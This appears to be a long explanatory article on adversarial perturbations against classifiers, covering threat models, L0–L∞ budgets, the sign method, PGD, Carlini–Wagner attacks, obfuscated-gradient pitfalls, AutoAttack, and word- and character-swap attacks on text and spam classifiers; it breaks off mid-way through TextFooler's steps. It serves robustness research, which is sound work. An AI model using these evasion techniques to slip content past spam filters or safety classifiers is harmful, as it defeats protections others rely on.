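# Continuous and Discrete Adversarial Perturbations in Threat Models for Classifiers

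## What counts as a continuous or a discrete change to an input

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an e-mail. Most classifiers today learn to do this from examples, and they make mistakes that an attacker can cause deliberately. An adversarial perturbation is a change made to an input in order to cause such a mistake.

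The components of a continuous perturbation can take any real value within a bound, as when an attacker brightens or darkens every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see. For a discrete perturbation, the attacker chooses from a finite or countable list of whole edits, such as swapping one word for another, adding a component to a program, or removing an edge from a graph (a set of points joined by links called edges). Most cases clearly fit one category, but some common ones, including ordinary digital images, do not, partly because "discrete" can describe the input, the edit, or the way of counting edits.

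### Two origins

The earliest attacks were discrete and came from spammers. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could be used to defeat another by learning which words to add to a spam message. In the same year, Nilesh Dalvi and others described how spammers got past linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, by inserting "good words" typical of honest mail. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) counts Dalvi's work among the studies that inspired later research on neural networks. Readers can see the added words, but this doesn't matter to the spammer as long as the message still works as an advertisement.

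Work on continuous perturbations and the term "adversarial examples" both go back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took an image x, with every pixel intensity between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l. They looked for the smallest change r, in straight-line distance, that makes the network label x + r as l while keeping every intensity in that range. The exact minimum is generally too hard to compute, so they approximated it. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. Against AlexNet, an image-recognition network, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in a standard digital image.

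In experiments on handwritten digits, the size of a change explained little of its effect on accuracy. A typical adversarial change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a simple network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable to people.

### The definition, and the threat model around it

Let f be a classifier and x an input with true label y, and suppose f(x) = y. The perturbation set S(x) contains every altered input that the attacker may submit in place of x. An adversarial example is any x′ in S(x) for which f(x′) ≠ y.

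The general definition does not require the change to be small; limiting its size is one of several ways to choose S(x). Xu and colleagues also set no size limit when they define adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. The requirement that changes be small came from work on images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still includes a very small distance between x and x′ in its account.

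The definition starts from a correctly labelled x because otherwise a change that corrects f's error on x would count as an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that some papers count any x′ that the classifier labels differently from x.

The label y must also remain correct for every input in S(x), or the classifier may be right to change its answer. This is hard to check because, as Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues (2024) remark in *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing*, recognising two objects as semantically similar is itself the classification task. Researchers therefore use a stand-in for similarity, such as a small numerical distance or a list of synonyms, and how convincing an experiment is depends on how reliably its stand-in preserves the correct label.

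The perturbation set is part of the threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted changes. Many papers group access and permitted changes under "capabilities", including *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The goal may be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular label t, so that f(x′) = t. In both cases, the attacker leaves the classifier unchanged. Tampering with the training data is a different kind of attack, called poisoning.

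A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, parameters and any defences. Among black-box attackers, who cannot see inside the model, Assion and colleagues distinguish those who see its probabilities, those who can make only a limited number of queries, those who see only the final label, and those who see no output. Even an attacker who sees no output can build a substitute model and attack that. The resulting examples may also fool the original model, since Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one network often fool another.

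Names for the attacker's level of access vary between papers. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) classifies attacks that query the model as "grey-box", while Xu and colleagues call them black-box and reserve "grey-box" for an attacker who uses full access to train an example-generating model and then works without that access. It is safer to check what an experiment let the attacker observe than to rely on the label. Researchers usually test defences against white-box attackers because, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues, a defence that withstands them also withstands black-box attackers, but the converse does not hold.

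Access also includes how an input reaches the model. Assion and colleagues distinguish an attacker who feeds numbers directly to the model from one who must place an object in front of a camera. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computing effort as a factor, which matters when there are billions of possible edits.

### Four measures of size

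To limit a change, a threat model needs a measure and a budget. For a vector v of n numbers the usual measures come from one formula, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give as

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives L1, the sum of the absolute changes, and p = 2 gives L2, the straight-line distance. As p grows without limit the largest component swamps the rest, which leaves L∞, the greatest change to any single number. L0 is the count of numbers that changed at all. Take v = (3, −4, 0, 0):

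- L0 = 2, since two entries differ from zero;
- L1 = 3 + 4 = 7;
- L2 = √(9 + 16) = 5;
- L∞ = 4.

L0 is not strictly a norm, because halving every entry of v halves the other three measures but leaves the count of nonzero entries at 2.

The choice among these four measures determines which attacks a budget allows. Suppose a greyscale image has 100 × 100 pixels with intensities from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1 under all four measures. Shifting all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives L0 = 10,000, L1 = 100, L2 = 1 and L∞ = 0.01. The two changes are the same size under L2, but a budget of L∞ ≤ 0.01 allows only the shift across all pixels, and a budget of L0 ≤ 1 allows only the single-pixel change.

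Even counting changes requires a convention for what counts as one change. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three colour values change, whereas an earlier attack that they test counts each value separately. Changing all three values of one pixel therefore counts as 1 change or 3, depending on the convention. They regard all these measures as approximations of what people notice and decline to say which is best.

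Under such a bound, S(x) is the norm ball of all points within distance ε of x. For discrete changes, S(x) is the set of inputs that an attacker can reach from x in at most k edits.

### Three senses of "discrete"

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents the attacker's options as a graph. Its nodes are the inputs that the attacker can produce, its edges are single edits, and each edge has a cost. An attack is a path from the original input to one that the classifier gets wrong, and its total cost is the sum of the edge costs along the path. The graph helps distinguish the senses of "continuous" and "discrete" because inputs, edits and costs are separate choices, and any of them can be discrete without the others.

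An input domain is discrete when there are gaps between valid inputs. Text inputs are discrete, and so are 8-bit images, which store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255.

Edits are discrete when the attacker picks from a list, whatever the domain. Wollschläger and colleagues describe a real-valued image in which the attacker can change N pixels, and each either keeps its value or takes one fixed corrupted value. The perturbation set then has 2ᴺ members (131,072 for N = 17), even though the space of images is infinite. Continuous edits can be multiplicative as well as additive. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) also considers multiplying each coordinate by a number between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

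The size of a change is discrete when it is measured by counting edits, as with L0, but discrete edits can also be subject to real-valued limits. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) replace words one at a time and limit two real-valued quantities. The first is the distance between the embeddings of the old and new messages, where a message's embedding is the average of the vectors of real numbers that a model uses to represent its words. The second is the change in the log probability that a language model assigns to the text.

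| Case | Domain of inputs | Edits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on an 8-bit image | Finite grid, whole numbers 0–255 | Any small real shift, then rounding | A norm, often L2 or L∞ |
| A few replaced pixels | The same finite grid | Discrete choice of place; nearly continuous choice of value | Number of pixels (L0) |
| A word swap | Sequences of words from a finite vocabulary | One listed word for another | Number of swaps, sometimes with a real-valued limit on change of meaning |
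| A shifted word embedding | Vectors of real numbers, few of which belong to words | Any real shift | A norm on the vectors |
| An integer column in a table | Whole numbers | Up or down in steps of 1 | Number of steps, or a price per step |

Faint noise is treated as a continuous change, although pixel values are discrete. The values are ordered and only 1/255 (about 0.004) apart on the 0-to-1 scale, and a pixel at 130 looks almost exactly like one at 131. An attacker can therefore ignore the gaps, use gradient methods, which follow the rate at which the classifier's output changes with each input number, and round at the end. Carlini and Wagner work this way. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) calls adversarial examples "real" before rounding and "integer" afterward, because an example that fools the network before rounding may not fool it afterward.

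The hard part of replacing pixels is choosing which ones to replace. There are about 167 billion ways to choose three pixels out of 10,000, and the attacker cannot move gradually from one choice to another. After choosing the pixels, the attacker again picks each new value from 256 closely spaced levels.

Words can't be changed in such small steps, so an attacker has to search over possible edits. In one spam message, Kuleshov and colleagues changed "application" to "petition", "accepted" to "recognized", and a few other words in similar ways. A neural network that had classified the original as spam with complete confidence then assigned a probability of 89% to "not spam". Over the whole spam collection, their attack replaced about a tenth of the words and cut the network's accuracy from 99.1% to 39.8%. Random alterations only reduced it to 98.6%, so the damage comes from the attacker's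 choice of changes, as it did with the digits.

Shifting a word's embedding is a continuous change, mathematically much closer to adding noise to an image than to replacing a word. But a sender transmits words, and most points near a word's vector don't correspond to any word. Kulynych and colleagues warn that changing a text's representation can produce one that matches no plausible text.

For integer features, the number of edits can equal a norm of the change. Kulynych and colleagues imagine a detector of automated Twitter accounts that uses an account's age in days and its number of replies, and they count each step up or down as 1. Adding three days and two replies gives a total of 5, which is the L1 distance, while the L0 distance is 2. The attacker could instead assign each step a price in money. Whether anyone can actually age an account by a day depends on the problem space (the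 world of actual accounts) and can't be determined from the feature space (the numbers the classifier reads).

Unordered categories have no obvious measure of how large a change is. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) gives the example of a program that calls the Windows function WriteFile. The call could be replaced with ReadFile, a different operation on the same medium, or with RegSetValueEx, a similar operation on a different medium. It is not obvious which change is smaller, so the limit has to come from knowledge of the domain. Genetics offers an unusually clear limit because different three-letter groups of DNA can encode the same amino acid. Kuleshov and colleagues set the distance between two sequences to zero if they yield the same protein and to infinity otherwise. Under a distance limit of zero, replacing an average of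 9–10% of the letters reduced the accuracy of a neural network that recognises mouse genes from 94.6% to 8.9%.

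## How small continuous changes are bounded and computed

Researchers treat the search for a small continuous change that fools a classifier as an optimisation problem. They use a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an input. The predicted label is less useful because it changes only when the input crosses a boundary between classes, so it usually doesn't show which direction to move the input. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls to 0.

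For an image x with correct label y, the attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and every component of x′ between 0 and 1.

The limit ε keeps x′ inside the norm ball, and the range from 0 to 1 keeps it a possible image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the problem this way and call the loss a surrogate, since the attacker wants a wrong label. The loss can be higher when the classifier is right than when it is wrong. With ten classes, the correct label can have the highest probability at 0.3 (a loss of 1.20), but not at 0.45 (a loss of 0.80) if another class has 0.5.

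### One step along the gradient

The gradient g of the loss is a list of n numbers, one per input component, which give the rate at which the loss rises as that component rises. For a small change δ, a first-order expansion gives

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ equals ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one, and it then adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The best change is therefore

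δ = ε · sign(g),

and it raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. A component with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, because under L∞ the extra movement uses up nothing. Under L2 every movement uses some of the budget, so the best change is proportional to the gradient, δ = εg/‖g‖₂.

The method needs only one gradient per image, computed the same way as in training. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε = 0.25 and caused a simple linear classifier to mislabel 99.9% of the altered images. A neural network mislabelled 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

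### Why tiny shifts add up

For a linear classifier the expansion is exact. Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x + b and chooses between two classes by its sign. The gradient of the score is w at every point. An attacker who wants to lower the score chooses δ = −ε · sign(w), which lowers it by ε‖w‖₁. This equals ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the n weights.

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Let the average absolute weight be 0.01 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314. The score then falls by

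0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96,

although no input moves by more than 0.032. An image with a score of 0.5 ends up at −0.46 and changes class. (The fall is slightly smaller if some inputs are already so near 0 or 1 that they have no room to move.)

Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and a coin toss decides whether each input moves up or down, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, 55 times smaller than the adversarial shift. This helps explain why heavy random noise did so much less damage to Szegedy's digit classifier than faint adversarial changes did.

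For a fixed L∞ size of change, the adversarial shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and the same average weight gives a shift of about 47. This probably overstates the growth, since classifiers with more inputs tend to have smaller weights. If the weights shrink so that ‖w‖₂ stays constant, the shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs, here by a factor of 7 rather than 49.

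Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect in a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They argue that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier.

The evidence on that argument is mixed. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and compute a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its sign-method counterpart lie in different regions, and that the adversarial direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. But Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's score along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found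 it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can hold, because the score changes almost linearly along a path through many regions if their slopes are similar. The sum of many small shifts still explains well why faint changes have large effects, but the gradient at the starting image may be a poor predictor of the network's behavior near the edge of the norm ball.

### Many steps within a fixed budget

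Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, recomputes the gradient as it goes. (The name comes from minimisation, although the attack climbs.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Under an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the norm ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
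3. Move every component by a step α in the direction that raises the loss, as in the sign method but with α smaller than ε.
4. Project the result back to the nearest allowed point.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then check the label.

In one line, with Π for the projection, the update is

x_new = Π(x_current + α · sign(g)).

Projection is easy here because the attacker can clip each component separately. With ε = 0.031, a component that began at 0.98 may take any value from 0.949 to 1. If a step takes it outside this range, projection moves it to the nearest limit, so 1.004 becomes 1 and 0.93 becomes 0.949.

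For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and took up to 20 steps of size 2. The steps could cover a distance of 40, five times the budget, so the search could reach the edge of the ball, move along it and turn back. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) still uses these proportions, taking 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each. It repeats the attack from three random starts and keeps the worst result for each image.

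The extra steps find errors that the sign method misses. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the sign method, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. Testing with the sign method alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten percentage points.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss in the ball, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found peaks that were far apart but almost equal in height. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that a few isolated higher peaks might exist. Later tests mostly support this conjecture. Croce and Hein attacked the CIFAR-10 network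 with a stronger set of methods and reduced its accuracy to 44.04%, only 3 points below the published figure they compared it with. On the corresponding MNIST network, however, a random search that used no gradients reduced accuracy more than any gradient attack they tried, so the gradient attacks had missed some adversarial examples.

### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner turn the problem around. Like Szegedy and colleagues before them, they set no budget and look for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a target label t. Because a condition on the label is hard to optimise, they replace it with a penalty:

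minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every component of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The function f is computed from the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. In its basic form, f is the amount by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the logit of t, or zero if t already has the highest logit. An attacker who wants a confident mistake can require the logit of t to exceed all others by a margin.

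The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. In an experiment on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, raising it when the attack fails and lowering it when the attack succeeds.

Carlini and Wagner avoid projection by writing each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), a smooth function that stays between 0 and 1 for every real number w, and then searching over w.

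The choice of f makes a large difference. Cross-entropy, which earlier papers had mostly suggested, was the worst of the seven functions compared. Its gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore so large that the size of the change no longer affected the search.

PGD either succeeds or fails on each image at one budget, and the share of images that survive is the robust accuracy at that budget. The minimum-distance attack finds a distance for each image, so one run covers every budget. If it finds distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for three images, one of them survives at a budget of 0.03 and none survives at 0.06. This attack takes much more computation, however. When comparing their functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, while a typical PGD run takes 20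 steps. Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout, so it usually uses the fixed-budget form.

### Why norms, and where they part from perception

Researchers adopted norms for images mainly as a stand-in for what people cannot see. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, since an 8-bit image discards them. Most experiments use larger budgets, which depend on the data. Mądry and colleagues allow 0.3 on MNIST, nearly ten times their budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The larger budget works for digits because almost all their pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read them after a large change.

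Norms also make the computation easier. A norm ball is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two images in it stays inside it. The range of valid pixel values is also convex, and so is its overlap with the ball. A point outside such a set has exactly one nearest point inside it (in straight-line distance), so the projection step is well defined. For L2 and L∞ balls, a short formula gives that nearest point. Nobody has a comparable formula for the set of all pictures that look the same to a person. Mądry and colleagues say that the allowed set should capture perceptual similarity, and they call for more comprehensive notions of that similarity.

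A norm fails as a stand-in for visibility when changes of equal size are not equally visible. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel in a photograph of a clear sky by 8/255. If every pixel becomes brighter, few viewers will notice. If the attacker brightens and darkens alternate square blocks, a faint chequerboard may show, although the same pattern would be hard to see in a photograph of gravel. All these changes have the same size under the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

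Changes that hardly matter to a viewer can also have large norms. If a 100 × 100 image consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel flips every pixel. The L∞ distance is then 1 and the L2 distance is 100, the largest values possible, but a viewer sees the same stripes. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees has a milder version of this effect along every sharp edge. Repainting a red car blue changes many pixel values by almost the whole range, but the image still shows a car. A ball of radius 8/255 around the original image contains none of these changed images, so robust accuracy at that budget does not measure how a classifier handles them.

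A budget can also be so large that the correct label no longer applies. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can set every pixel of any image to the same mid-grey. Mądry and colleagues use this fact against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. No classifier can recognise a grey rectangle, so the reported accuracy must reflect a weak attack. (Whether a real attacker needs to hide the change at all is a separate question, and it depends on the setting.)

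### When a failed attack looks like robustness

The 70% figure came from tests that used only the sign method. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on the true value, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more images. An attack can fail because it takes too few steps or because the gradient it follows is misleading.

The simplest way to make a gradient useless to an attack is to multiply all the logits by a large positive constant. The classifier still makes the same decisions, so it is just as vulnerable. If there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 3, the other class has a probability of about 5%, and the cross-entropy loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying the logits by 100 increases the difference to 300. The other class's probability falls to around 10⁻¹³⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The computed gradient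 is then also zero, so an attack that follows it never leaves its starting point.

Croce and Hein found this fault in a published defence. A gradient attack using cross-entropy left the network with 79.67% accuracy, while their full set of attacks left it with 40.22%. For another defence, the corresponding figures were 89.48% and 0%. For the first defence, dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

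Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on gradients that attacks could not use. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the budgets the original papers had set. Some defences processed the image with an operation that has no usable derivative. If the operation returns nearly the same image, an attacker can apply it when computing the output and ignore it when computing the gradient. Others added randomness, which an attacker can overcome by averaging the gradient over many random draws. A few ran long chains of computation in which the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded, and for these the attackers rewrote the problem in terms of a better-behaved variable.

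The same paper lists five warning signs of a misleading gradient:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attacker who cannot see inside the model does better than one who can;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate;
- an attack with no budget at all still fails on some images.

Many researchers now use the list as a test that a defence can pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the signs do not appear in every case, so their absence proves little. They are mainly concerned with defences that inject random noise. Athalye and his co-authors had already warned that the list might not cover every case.

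Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a standard minimum test. It combines four attacks and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that begin with a large step and halve it when progress slows. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack looks for the smallest successful change, and the fourth is a random search that needs no gradients. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 published models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

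AutoAttack is still the usual starting point. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference ranking of robust models. Papers on new defences often add other checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack but also varies the attack strength and compares white-box and black-box attacks. These checks are useful, but they rely on the same warning signs that Popovic and colleagues consider inconclusive.

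Watching the attack's progress is not a reliable check either. Durgule recorded every step of PGD against small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Networks with quite different robust accuracies produced similar loss curves and steady gradients. The study covers only one small architecture, but it gives a reason not to treat a smooth search as evidence that it has found the worst case.

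A standard attack can also overestimate robustness if it pursues the wrong goal. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives every real class a "dummy" partner, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs. The network is trained to put adversarial images of a cat in the "dummy cat" class, which the system then reports as "cat". AutoAttack pushes the image away from "cat", but the easiest change moves it into "dummy cat", so the final answer is still correct. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the defence's robust accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under DAWA, which pushes the image away from both classes at once.

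For this reason, a careful evaluation includes an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, but such attacks are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of work on robustness testing, likewise finds no single procedure that deals with misleading gradients in every setting.

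## How discrete changes are bounded and searched for

PGD's small steps and projection don't work for word swaps, because an attacker can't move gradually from "good" to "decent" and no formula gives the nearest permitted sentence. The attacker has to search a finite set of altered inputs, which is usually too large to check completely.

### What the attacker may change

The simplest limit is a maximum number of edits. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacks classifiers that read text one character at a time. It allows at most r "flips" from one character to another, which keeps the altered text within an L0 distance of r of the original. In the main experiment, r is 10% of the characters. The word-level attack in *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) targets classifiers that label Bangla text as positive, negative or neutral, and can change at most 20% of the tokens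 (words or pieces of words).

Counting the positions that differ can overstate an edit that changes the length of the text. Deleting one letter turns "stone" into "tone", but all five positions then differ. Edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, so it counts this change as 1. HotFlip represents a deletion as a run of character flips, because every later character in the word moves left. It divides the estimated effect of a run of N flips by √(2N), so that an edit doesn't score highly just because it moves many letters.

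Limiting the number of changed words doesn't ensure that a text keeps its meaning, since replacing "good" with "bad" is a single swap that reverses a review. Attacks on words therefore usually restrict substitutes to the words whose embeddings are closest to the original word's. But ordinary embeddings also place opposites close together, because words like "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences. Kuleshov and colleagues use vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together, and they permit the 20 nearest words that are the same part of speech. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses the same vectors and permits up to 50 words with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. These lists ignore context. For example, one of Kuleshov's altered news stories has "petition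 responsibility" where the original had "claim responsibility".

A similarity threshold can catch some of these errors by comparing whole texts. Jin and colleagues convert both texts into vectors with a sentence encoder and reject any candidate whose similarity score is too low. Ahmed and colleagues do the same with a multilingual encoder and a threshold of 0.7. Jin and colleagues describe comparing each candidate with the original text, but their printed algorithm compares it with the current, partly altered version. Every swap can then pass the threshold even if the final text's similarity to the original falls below it.

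For genes, the requirement that the protein stay exactly the same replaces the threshold, but it still allows many sequences. Kuleshov's sequences have up to 400 letters, or 133 codons (the three-letter groups that encode amino acids). If each amino acid could be encoded by three different codons, about 3 × 10⁶³ sequences of that length would yield the same protein.

### Counting, and what greedy search misses

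Take a sentence of 20 words, with 8 permitted substitutes for each word and a budget of k = 3 swaps. The attacker can make:

- 20 × 8 = 160 sentences with one swap;
- 190 × 8² = 12,160 sentences with two swaps, since there are 190 pairs of words;
- 1,140 × 8³ = 583,680 sentences with three swaps.

If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight possible substitutes and an attacker may replace up to three words, there are 596,000 possible altered sentences. A computer could try them all, but a 200-word text with up to 20 replacements has about 2 × 10⁴⁵ altered versions.

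Greedy search chooses one swap at a time, keeping the best one before looking for the next. It tries 20 × 8 = 160 sentences for the first swap, 19 × 8 = 152 for the second and 18 × 8 = 144 for the third, or 456 in total. In the 200-word case, it tries 30,480 sentences.

For a linear classifier, greedy search always finds the best combination, because each swap changes the score by a fixed amount regardless of the other swaps. Most classifiers aren't like this. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", where "hard" and "resist" both sound negative alone but together express praise. The effect of changing one word can therefore depend on whether the other has changed.

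Suppose the correct label leads by 1.0, the attack succeeds when this margin falls below 0, and the attacker may make two swaps:

| Swaps made | Margin of the correct label |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| A | 1.1 |
| B | 1.2 |
| C | 0.7 |
| D | 0.8 |
| C and D | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.8 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
| A and B | −0.4 |

Greedy search picks swap C, then D, and fails. Swaps A and B together would have succeeded, but greedy search misses them because each one alone makes the classifier more confident. A failed greedy search rules out only the sentences it tried, which leaves more than 99.9% of the perturbation set unchecked in the 20-word case.

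Beam search keeps the b best sentences at each step instead of one. A beam of 10 would try up to 3,120 sentences in the 20-word case. It would still miss A and B if ten other swaps looked better at the first step. Ebrahimi and colleagues found a beam of 10 clearly better than greedy search, especially when they required a confident mistake. But Kuleshov and colleagues found that a wider beam didn't noticeably improve their altered texts, and they used b = 1, which is greedy search.

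*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports that a model can seem misleadingly robust when the attack's search budget is small. Its attacks on models that rank search results or grade a chatbot's answers use a beam search that keeps 16 beams, scores 256 candidates per step and runs for up to 512 steps.

An experiment with no search is weaker still. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, such as "netw0rk" for "network", extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. None got past a classifier with 98.75% accuracy. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or a text. But their image attacks followed the classifier's gradient, while their text edits were chosen without using the classifier, so the experiment can't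 separate the effect of input type from that of search quality.

### Estimating every swap from one gradient

An attacker who can see inside the model doesn't have to try each edit to estimate its effect. HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per symbol in the alphabet, all 0 except for a 1 at the current character. Flipping a to b lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to these entries, the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

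g_b − g_a.

Suppose that at the last letter of "mood" the gradient of the loss is 0.2 for "d", 0.9 for "P" and −0.1 for "s". Changing "d" to "P" should raise the loss by 0.7, and changing it to "s" should lower it by 0.3. In one of the paper's examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for a news story about Soweto from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible flip. A 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet has 13,800 possible flips. With a beam of 10 and 20 flips, HotFlip needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while testing every flip at every stage would take about 2.8 million queries.

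The estimate is rougher than the one for images because an image attack moves each pixel by a few hundredths, while a flip moves two entries by a full unit, over which the gradient can change. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recompute the gradient after each flip. On AG News, a collection of news stories in four topics, their attack succeeded on more than 90% of texts even when they required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong label. When they required only 50% confidence, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters.

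Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack on whole words did much worse. They targeted a convolutional network, which scans short runs of words, trained to tell positive sentences in film reviews from negative ones. Each replacement word needed the same part of speech as the original and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and the attack could not replace function words such as "the". With one or two swaps, it succeeded on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the network had classified correctly.

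### Ranking the words first

TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, needs no gradient. The attacker sees the classifier's labels and confidence scores and proceeds as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score for the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score.
2. Sort the words by this measure of importance and discard function words.
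3. For the most important word, list the permitted substitutes that leave the sentence similar enough.
4. If any of them changes the label, keep the one that preserves the most similarity and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the substitute that lowers the correct label's score most, and go on to the next word.

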